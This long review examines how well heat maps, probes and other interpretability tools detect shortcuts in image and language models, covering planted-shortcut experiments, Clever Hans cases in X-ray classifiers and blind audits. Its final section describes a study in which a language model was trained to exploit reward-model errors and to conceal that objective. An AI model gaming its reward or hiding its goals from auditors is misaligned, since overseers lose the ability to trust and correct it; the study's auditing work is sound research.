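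The random BERT case involves both estimation error and mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and it is for someone who wants to certify a mechanism. But an auditor who only wants to refute a claim doesn't need to find the one correct explanation. For that auditor, mismatch is the greater danger because it leads them to reject a claim that the evidence doesn't bear on.

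The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised networks as well as the trained one. If *k* out of *B* randomised networks do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is:

- p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and with 100 it is about 1%.

The researchers tried this with 100 randomised networks on three tasks. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomised networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the randomised networks. The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the model Pythia-160m. The researchers kept its embeddings, the lists of numbers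 with which the model first represents each word, and randomised the layers above. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

Suppose a developer claims that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment. The probe's accuracy doesn't refute this, because untrained networks do about as well. But requiring the trained network to beat untrained ones also makes the auditor more likely to fail to refute a false claim. BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that this experiment was too weak to establish, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

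Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. So if an auditor finds a feature labelled "hospital tag", it may reflect the input rather than anything the model learned.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Researchers need trained networks with and without a particular flaw to find out whether a tool responds to that flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such networks for three tasks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The others were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify ten breeds of dog.

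For one version of the hand task, the researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training image in the pre-puberty class. Other versions used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as the signal instead. To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to untagged images that the model had not classified as pre-puberty and counted how many switched to that class. They considered a model flawed if more than 85% switched, and clean if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals and every class.

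They tested three families of tools on these models:

- **Attribution methods:** gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- **Concept activation:** the user supplies images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag. The method, called TCAV, trains a linear classifier to find the direction in the activations that represents the concept, then measures how strongly moving in that direction affects the score for a class.
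- **Training-point ranking:** influence functions estimate which training images had the greatest effect on the model's error for a given image.

The visible signals were fairly easy to find when the researchers knew what to look for. They used SSIM to compare each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, and above 0.75 is high. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for hand X-rays with the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur.

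For training-point ranking, the researchers had to choose an image that contained the signal. When they did, the top-ranked training images also tended to contain it. The share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, a standard measure of quality, rose in the flawed models, so a user who relied on it would have become more confident in them.

An auditor who has never thought of hospital tags may look only at X-rays without them. On these images, the researchers could not distinguish the flawed models from the clean ones by their TCAV scores for bones and joints. The maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did differ between flawed and clean models, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, but an auditor would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ to recognize this as a warning. When the researchers automatically cut images into segments and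 treated each segment as a possible concept, they isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

### False alarms on clean models

Adebayo and colleagues also added the tag to images and drew heat maps for the clean models. The table shows how closely each kind of model's maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

| Method | Hands: flawed / clean | Knees: flawed / clean | Dogs: flawed / clean |
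|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Every method gave the tag considerable weight in models that barely used it. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the tag-only map more closely for the clean models than for the flawed ones. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for clean models on all three tasks, so the researchers call it more prone to false alarms. But it also had the widest gap between flawed and clean models on the knee and dog tasks, so an auditor could learn more by comparing its map of a suspect model with its map of a clean one than by looking at the first map alone.

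Unlike the misses, these false alarms undermine refutation. If the developers of these clean models had truthfully said that the tag hardly ever decides a diagnosis, an auditor with a heat map would have had apparent evidence against them.

The table doesn't show how often that would happen, because it gives average similarities instead of rates. Suppose an auditor counts the tag as highlighted when its score is above some threshold, and that this is true for 80% of flawed models and 60% of clean ones. A highlighted tag then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which raises the probability that a model is flawed from 20% to only 25%. The real figures could be better or worse, depending on how much the scores vary between models.

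Whether these were false alarms depends on the claim being tested. A model counted as clean if the tag rarely changed its *decision*, but the tag could still have changed its output slightly, and gradients register even tiny effects. The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the tag had some influence, but they were misleading about whether it can change a diagnosis, which is the narrower question a hospital would care about.

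TCAV did better here because it didn't indicate that the clean models relied on the planted signals. Of the three families, it seems the best suited to refuting a claim, if the auditor has thought of the flaw and can collect images that show it.

### People looking for the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues then tested the explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either with explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or with no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts.

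Without a warning, no method led participants to clearly reject the flawed models. The median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Among participants who had the warning, only those with TCAV rejected the flawed models, with a median of 2. Those who had the warning but no explanation gave the flawed models 4 and the clean ones 3, so just knowing that shortcuts were possible didn't help them much.

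SmoothGrad had a slight effect in the right direction. Participants who used it gave clean models a median rating of 4 and flawed models a median of 3, with or without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so giving it isn't refusing to recommend the model. TCAV also made participants more cautious about clean models, as those who had a warning rated them only 3.

The problem extends beyond heat maps and neural networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who gave people simple linear models of house prices. The participants found it hard to spot mistakes even when they could see the models' coefficients.

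### A trained classifier in place of a person

People might miss a shortcut because the heat map contains no sign of it, or because they can't recognise the sign. To find out which, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a classifier. For each of three shortcuts (a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise across the whole image), they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell flawed models from clean ones, using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on the other 30 of each.

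The classifier was right much more often than chance. The researchers report a single accuracy figure across equal numbers of flawed and clean models. If the classifier was equally accurate on both, its detection and false-alarm rates would be as follows.

| Explanation | Flaw | Flat shapes: detection / false alarms | 3D shapes: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Stripe | 83% / 17% | 99.6% / 0.4% |
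| Integrated Gradients | Noise | 72% / 28% | 98.7% / 1.3% |
| Influential training images | Stripe | 88% / 12% | 87% / 13% |
| Influential training images | Noise | 80% / 20% | 70% / 30% |
| Concept extraction | Stripe | 71% / 29% | 72% / 28% |
| Concept extraction | Noise | 74% / 26% | 57% / 43% |

For the stripe on flat shapes, an alarm based on Integrated Gradients would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, enough to raise a 20% suspicion that a model is flawed to 55%. On 3D shapes the ratio appears to be in the hundreds, but 30 clean models are too few to establish that. A tool with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 30 clean models, and its ratio would be about 10 even with perfect sensitivity.

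The classifier could detect the flaw even from heat maps of images that lacked the planted signal and came from unrelated classes. On the 3D shapes, it sorted these heat maps with at least 98% accuracy, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of the flaw in them.

The experiment by Cardozo and colleagues shows that heat maps can contain far more evidence of a flaw than people get from them. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* shortcuts, but the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the image being explained didn't have to show it. The classifier had learned from 70 models with that shortcut, so somebody had to think of it first. Anyone who thought of it could also add the stripe to some images and see whether the model's answers change, which takes much less work than training 140 models.

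They also criticise the similarity scores in the 2022 study. They invented an ideal heat map that always highlighted what the model used, and a useless one made of pure noise. Compared with the correct answer, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so the measure, SSIM, hardly distinguished them. The high score for noise may partly reflect how they applied SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images have a similarity below 0.0003, and the SSIM formula contains constants that push the score towards 1 when the pictures have little contrast. Either way, a score of 0.76 does not mean that a map is 76% correct.

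Heat maps have also done well on chest X-rays. In *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), Sun, Koch and Baumgartner planted three kinds of artefact in a diagnosis task and compared five methods that explain a model after training. SHAP performed best, and the researchers judged it reliable enough to identify faulty models.

### Models that have no alternative to the shortcut

When researchers plant a shortcut, the model may still use the legitimate features too. A map that highlights the bones of a tagged hand may therefore be correct, even if the tag can override them. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on an earlier set of dog and bird images with planted backgrounds could classify accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone.

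In one experiment, researchers gave photographs of birds random labels, then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network could be accurate only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, and for these an attribution method should have assigned nearly all of the attribution to the altered area.

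None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of the attribution there on average, while random scores would have placed 40%. It did better when a watermark was more visible, although auditors most need help with alterations that are hard to see. The methods also tended to miss cases in which a network gave a negative answer because the watermark was *absent*. A correct map would highlight the empty space where the watermark would have been, but few people would know how to interpret that.

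Zhou and colleagues used a similar design to test attention weights, the subject of the 2019 dispute. They labelled beer reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The models were over 97% accurate, which they could only have achieved by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

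The next experiment measured something close to a false-alarm rate. The articles in one half of each review still revealed the label, while those in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word and revealed nothing. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones received 12.6%, though each group made up about 4% of the words. Seeing an article receive three times its proportional share of attention would therefore have given an auditor no reason to think that the model used it. With the halves reversed, the informative articles received 15.9% and the uninformative ones 5.9%, but the results varied greatly between training runs.

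### Features that appear only after training

The most direct way to look for false alarms is to show the model a clue it had no chance to learn from. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary data and added a clue only at test time. For a classifier of circles and squares, the clue was a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every square. For a text classifier that looked for the words "apple" and "banana", they inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of the positive sentences. For tables of numbers, they replaced an irrelevant column with one that tracked the correct answer.

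The explanations got worse in all three settings. On the tables, where the researchers knew which columns mattered, the attributions' agreement with the truth fell by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model and method. On the images, the researchers measured to what extent the attributions highlighted pixels whose removal changed the output. This score fell from 36.8% to 17.1% for SHAP and from 38.8% to 25.6% for Integrated Gradients. Several maps highlighted the new pixel.

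Tan and colleagues interpret this as after-the-fact justification, in which attribution methods credit anything that goes along with the answer. That explanation is doubtful for some of the methods. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how much the output changes, so if the bright pixel had no effect on the output, it would score zero. Exactly computed Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP scores would also be zero, because both methods satisfy the dummy property. Where these methods gave the pixel a nonzero score, either the calculation was inexact or the model did respond to the pixel. A response is plausible because training on images without a bright corner pixel does not teach a network to disregard one.

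Such a score would correctly refute the claim that the pixel has no effect on the output, but it would not show that the model had learned the pixel as a shortcut. An auditor can test for a learned shortcut by removing the pixel from many images and checking whether the answers change. LIME, by contrast, can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores completely.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run": before using a tool on a real model, developers should train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the tool highlights it. This tests only for misses. An auditor who intends to refute claims also needs a dry run on models that receive the same feature but don't use it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their clean models. Both dry runs assume that nobody has tampered with the explanations. But developers can train a model so that its explanations look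 harmless, and a tool may then miss flaws that it found easily in the dry run.

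## Cases in which heat maps exposed a failure

In those experiments, the researchers knew what flaw to look for because they had planted it. Heat maps have also exposed accidental flaws in models that scored well on their tests. Researchers call such a flaw a Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

### The horse and the questioner

Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read and work out the day of the week for a given date. Oskar Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* (1911) how he tested these abilities by changing what the questioner knew.

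In one test, Hans had to tap the number on a card. He was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had seen the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 right. Only the men's knowledge had changed, so the results refuted the claim that Hans could add, though they didn't show what he was doing instead.

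Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans's taps reached the right number. The movements were so small that observers with stopwatches struggled to tell whether von Osten's jerk came before Hans stopped tapping. In three of six series of measurements, they recorded the jerk as coming first less than half the time.

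Pfungst settled the matter by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. About 25 more tests like this had similar results. He had learned which movement to try by watching the questioners. His observations were unreliable, but the test didn't depend on them.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

In the best-known case in machine learning, two image classifiers did almost equally well at finding the pictures with horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. A deep neural network had an average precision of 81.6%, and a Fisher vector classifier had 80.5%. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that summarises small patterns across an image and applies a linear formula to the summary. It was natural to infer from these scores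 that both classifiers recognised horses.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used LRP to draw heat maps for a deep network and an older classifier. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. On some pictures, the older classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. The researchers then found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures in the collection, which nobody had reported in almost a decade.

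Removing the tag from a picture of a horse stopped the older classifier from finding a horse in it, but hardly changed the deep network's answer. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car in a green meadow made the older classifier label it a horse.

Each edit refutes the claim that this classifier finds horses by recognising the animal. Removing the tag showed that the horse in that picture was not enough for the classifier to detect one, and adding the tag to the car showed that the classifier didn't need a horse. But the edits provide little evidence about the four-fifths of horse pictures without a tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, where the maps highlighted hurdles and other parts of the scene.

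The deep network passed the test with the tag, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so its developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around an aeroplane, the padding was usually plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked at the network's heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing anything wrong. They found the problem only with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks all the maps for one kind of object to the same size, groups similar maps and picks out groups that are clearly separate from the rest. For aeroplanes, one group of maps highlighted the padding. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

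The maps contained evidence of the failure from the start, as they did in the experiment by Cardozo and colleagues, where a trained classifier recognised flaws that people couldn't see. An auditor who inspected the maps by eye and reported no problem would have been wrong about the aeroplanes.

### Would the tag have been bright anyway?

The horse study is often cited as proof that heat maps reveal shortcuts, but its map is evidence only if the tag would be darker on the map of a classifier that hadn't learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it couldn't help a classifier tell them apart. The third had no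 watermarks.

Models trained on the first set learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. The researchers then drew heat maps with five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of model, even those trained on photographs without watermarks, and an edge detector produced similar pictures. Whether a photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how brightly the watermark area showed up, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%.

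A bright watermark in this experiment therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a learned shortcut. The maps may still have correctly shown that the watermark affected the output. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark, so they responded to it slightly. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the maps' scores, which can contain information that the brightness doesn't.

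The horse study offers a limited comparison between maps, since the deep network's map stayed dark over the tag. But the two classifiers had very different designs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for them. Either of these could explain why the maps differed. The maps alone would therefore have been weak evidence against the older classifier, but the evidence from the edits holds even if the tag would have been bright on any map.

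### COVID-19 classifiers and the limits of external tests

DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays from Spain, and the classifiers lost half their performance. The drop refuted the claim that such networks would work as well elsewhere, but it didn't show why they failed.

The researchers first tested other explanations for the gap in performance. Simpler networks are sometimes less prone to learn shortcuts, but here they did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the positive patients might have had nothing visible on their X-rays, but a gap remained when the researchers counted only those in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks did well on unseen Spanish images but badly on the original collection.

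The heat maps often highlighted the side markers, which led DeGrave and colleagues to test the effect of swapping them. Swapping random patches had less effect, so the networks weren't just reacting to the images being altered.

The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to sit at a different height in the two collections. When the researchers moved the strip of the image containing the collarbones to the top edge, the predicted odds rose. This supports the idea that the networks used the patient's position. However, the edit is cruder than swapping a marker because it produces an X-ray that no patient could have, and that unnatural appearance might explain part of the effect.

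An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 45% of patients without it were men at two hospitals, a network that ignored the lungs and predicted COVID-19 for every man would score about 0.58 at both, slightly better than guessing. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, about as well in the new hospitals as in the old ones. The differences in patients' positions also appeared in the new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, since half of it was lost in the external test and shortcuts could explain some of the rest.

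An auditor therefore has reason to suspect a shortcut if performance falls on an external test, but little reassurance if it doesn't. Editing the image can reveal a shortcut in either case.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* describes networks trained on X-rays from across the UK's National Health Service, a source that avoids the worst problem with the earlier collections. Heat maps still highlighted annotations and medical devices. The researchers cropped the X-rays to the area around the lungs and trained new networks, rather than editing the highlighted features and testing the original networks. The new networks did slightly worse at British hospitals, which the paper attributes to the loss of shortcuts outside the lungs. But cropping may also have removed useful information, and the new networks may have learned to use different features than the original ones did.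 The paper says that the highlighted features "possibly" represent reliance on shortcuts, which is the strongest claim the maps can support, but the heading above that passage mentions reliance without this qualifier.

### Shortcuts that other models inherit

A shortcut can do more damage in a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that other developers build on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in several models trained without task-specific labels. They built a COVID-19 classifier on one of these, the medical model PubMedCLIP. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the positive and negative cases. It made no mistakes on images from the large American archive, but on images from the public repository it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

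To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, a version of LRP for pairs of images that a model treats as similar. It scores pairs of features, one from each image, by how much each pair contributes to the similarity. For two X-rays of patients with COVID-19, it highlighted the writing on them. This could explain the false alarms, because X-rays from the repository might contain writing whether or not the patient had COVID-19. The error rates fit that explanation but don't prove it, since the repository's images may have other things in common.

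The researchers had stronger evidence about CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text. BiLRP highlighted a logo in the corner of two pictures of garbage trucks. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, so that it no longer helped to tell the trucks apart, accuracy fell to 80.5%. This refutes the claim that the logo makes no difference. It also shows that the problem was limited, because the classifier still got four out of five pictures right.

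For two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, the heat maps for pictures of fish highlighted the people in them. The researchers kept only the pictures that contained people and balanced the numbers of each kind of fish. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one model and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. Choosing pictures is a weaker test than editing them, because pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, such as showing less of the fish.

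Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a system that looks for defects in manufactured goods by comparing each picture with pictures of defect-free ones. Its F1 score was 0.92. The heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but the background also contributed to the system's output. To trace this, the researchers broke each picture down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and applied LRP to those as well as to the pixels. The background's contribution came mainly from the finest patterns.

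They tested this by changing the software that shrinks the pictures before inspection. The new version smoothed away fine detail, which is normally an improvement. The system then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80. This test is more realistic than pasting a copyright tag onto a car, because a factory might well update its image software.

### Brain scans and retraining

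Sometimes researchers change the training data and train a new model instead of editing the inputs to the old one. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, using 990 brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it. Many groups prepare such scans with software that removes the skull and leaves only the brain. For a network trained on these stripped scans, LRP maps highlighted the outline of the brain, where the software had made its cut. People would naturally expect the network to examine the brain tissue instead, including the contrast between grey and white matter.

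The researchers converted the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds and trained new networks on each version. The conversion removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Scans used for training and testing | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
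| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

When the skull was removed from the scans, networks trained on purely black-and-white versions were nearly as accurate as networks trained on every shade of grey. This refutes the claim that a network needs the contrast between grey and white matter to reach about 80% accuracy. It doesn't quite show that the original networks ignored that contrast, because a network may rely on it when it is available and learn to use something else when it isn't. Running the original networks on scans with altered tissue but the same outline would test directly whether they used it.

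Whether the outline is a shortcut is also debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a doctor might consider the brain's shape a legitimate sign of it. Tinauer and colleagues treat the outline as a possibly unintended clue because preprocessing made it prominent. A heat map and a retraining experiment can help show that a network uses the outline, but deciding whether it should takes medical knowledge.

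### Whether the researchers needed the maps

In the strongest of these cases, a heat map drew attention to a feature, and changing that feature refuted a claim about the model. The edit would have been just as convincing if the idea for it had come from a guess. Heat maps may still be useful to auditors, because they can suggest which features to edit.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses an image generator to change one suspected factor in an X-ray, such as the view from which it was taken, and checks whether a classifier's answer about fluid around the lungs changes. When the view was strongly linked to fluid in the training data, the answer changed at a rate of 0.593. Adding generated X-rays to the training data reduced this rate to 0.115. The test needs no heat map, and it works even if all the available test images contain the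 same bias as the training data.

*RoentMod* (2026) added artificial signs of disease to real X-rays that had none, and measured how much this changed a classifier's predictions for each condition studied. Heat maps usually come first, but *RoentMod* used them only afterwards, to check whether the added signs had caused the changes.

Both methods require someone to choose what to change. The choice was easy here because doctors already know that the view matters and which diseases to try. But nobody had thought to test the source tag at the bottom left of the images that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied. They argue that testing a model on every possible variation of its input is practically impossible. Nobody noticed the tags for a decade, which they cite as evidence that watching a model's answers isn't enough.

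Mr Schillings, who often worked with the original Clever Hans, tried to disturb the horse's performance by moving about, and concluded that Hans didn't respond to visual signals. Pfungst later found that Hans ignored sideways movements of the head, and even a hand going into a pocket full of carrots, but stopped for upward movements, especially a jerk of the head. Schillings was right to test how Hans responded to movement, but he reached the wrong conclusion because he hadn't tried the movements that mattered.

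A tool can help an auditor choose edits even if its output is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an X-ray has 50 regions, one of which contains a shortcut, and a heat map highlights that region with a probability of 80% and each of the others with a probability of 20%. Any highlighted region then has only about a 7.5% chance of containing the shortcut, which is too low to refute a claim about the model. But an auditor who edits only the highlighted regions will make about 11 edits on average instead of 50, and will find the shortcut four times out of five. Making fewer edits matters most when a person has to decide each time whether to remove, move or replace the feature and what would make a fair control.

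This is a reason to use some method of generating ideas, but heat maps are not the only one. A program could cover each of 400 patches in each of 10,000 photographs and record how the answers change. That would take four million runs of the classifier, which is feasible for a small model, and it would probably have found the source tag. But this technique, called occlusion, is itself an attribution method, so the auditor would still be using a heat map, made by editing the images. It might also have missed the padding, because covering one patch leaves most of the border visible.

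DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing images, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed how opaque the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the edges of the image. These were the same suspicious features the heat maps had highlighted, and this method found them without using the classifiers. The classifiers usually reversed their answers on the altered X-rays. Because the networks had changed many things at once, the researchers still had to swap the markers separately to find out whether the markers affected the classifiers' answers.

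Looking for conspicuous objects might also have exposed these failures. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, an edge detector highlighted the watermark about as clearly as the attribution methods did. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find that ordinary classifiers use the logo on garbage trucks, but other researchers had already reported this. The cases show that heat maps can lead researchers to the right edit. To show that they do this better than simpler methods, someone would have to give several teams the same flawed models and different tools.

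### Flaws with no place on a map

A heat map can highlight source tags, markers and logos because each occupies a particular spot, but some shortcuts are spread over the whole image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of these in COVID-19 X-rays, contrast and sharpness. Both depend on the machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. If the positive and negative X-rays come from different hospitals, a network can tell them apart by their sharpness.

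Such a network could take its information from any edge in the image, including the edges of ribs and blood vessels in the lungs. Its heat map might then highlight the lungs and look reassuring. The developer could even be right that the network "reads only the lungs", although it doesn't detect signs of COVID-19. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs wouldn't help, because the lungs are as sharp or as blurred as the rest of the image.

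Zhang and colleagues looked for these shortcuts in the data instead of the maps. They took 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, changed the sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. They trained other networks the same way to detect changes in contrast. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, these "detectives" could learn only the property the researchers had changed.

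The researchers then checked each detective for misses and false alarms, using COVID-19 X-rays from one American health system. The positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same period, so a detective should be unable to separate them. The scores were close to chance, from 0.47 to 0.56. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, the matching detectives separated the groups perfectly.

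Finally, they ran the detectives on four other collections of COVID-19 X-rays:

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists from public sources | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| BIMCV, from 11 Spanish hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, from many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A network that had learned nothing about COVID-19 could identify most of the positive cases in COVIDx from the sharpness of the images. An ordinary classifier trained on COVIDx scored a perfect 1.00 on test images from the same collection, but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the American health system's data scored 0.78 on test images from that system and about the same on the other collections, between 0.75 and 0.79.

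The detectives refute the claim that sharpness and contrast reveal nothing about the diagnosis in COVIDx. They don't show that the COVIDx classifier used either property, because they never examine that classifier. Side markers or other differences between the sources could also explain why it did badly elsewhere. An auditor could check whether it relied on sharpness by sharpening or blurring its X-rays and running it again. The detectives' results would have suggested this test, and an ordinary heat map probably wouldn't have.

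The factory inspection system had a similar flaw, which Kauffmann and colleagues did find with an attribution method, by scoring wave patterns as well as pixels. So a shortcut that can't be shown on a map of pixels may still show up on another kind of map. But researchers have to suspect that fine detail matters before they make that map, just as Zhang and colleagues had to suspect sharpness before training a detector for it.

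### What the published cases leave out

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), a review, has a table of more shortcuts from fields as different as medical imaging, language processing and finance, with the misleading feature and the resulting problem for each field. These examples establish that shortcuts are common and that researchers can find them, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often a heat map reveals a shortcut when one exists, because nobody lists the models in which one went unnoticed.

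Published cases don't show how often heat maps find flaws, because a team that misses a flaw usually has nothing to report. If three teams examine flawed models with heat maps and all three find the flaw, they publish three case reports. If 30 teams do this and only three find the flaw, the literature contains the same three reports, although the maps' sensitivity is 10% instead of 100%. The padding shortcut is one of the few misses on record, and we know about it only because the same researchers later found it by another method.

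False alarms are just as hard to count, because a team that sees a highlighted side marker, swaps it and finds no effect has little to publish. Even a thorough case report may leave most of the highlighted features untested. The maps for the COVID-19 classifiers highlighted about six kinds of feature outside the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues describe separate edits for only two, the markers and the shoulders. Both edits had an effect. Even if edits to the other features had no effect, which would make most of the highlights false alarms, the case against the classifiers would be just as strong.

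## Blind audits and prediction tests on language models

In a blind audit, the experimenters know what is wrong with the model but don't tell the auditors, so they can count the auditors' misses, which published case reports leave out. Researchers have run several blind audits on language models, usually by training a habit or goal into a model and asking other people or models to find it.

### A model trained to please its graders

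The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, a hidden objective. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

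The model also began to exploit errors outside the 47. The 52 habits had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly gave them high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Three teams could examine a sample of the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. The successful teams found the few training documents that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. They also had other clues, such as the model giving itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy when asked to rate its own personality.

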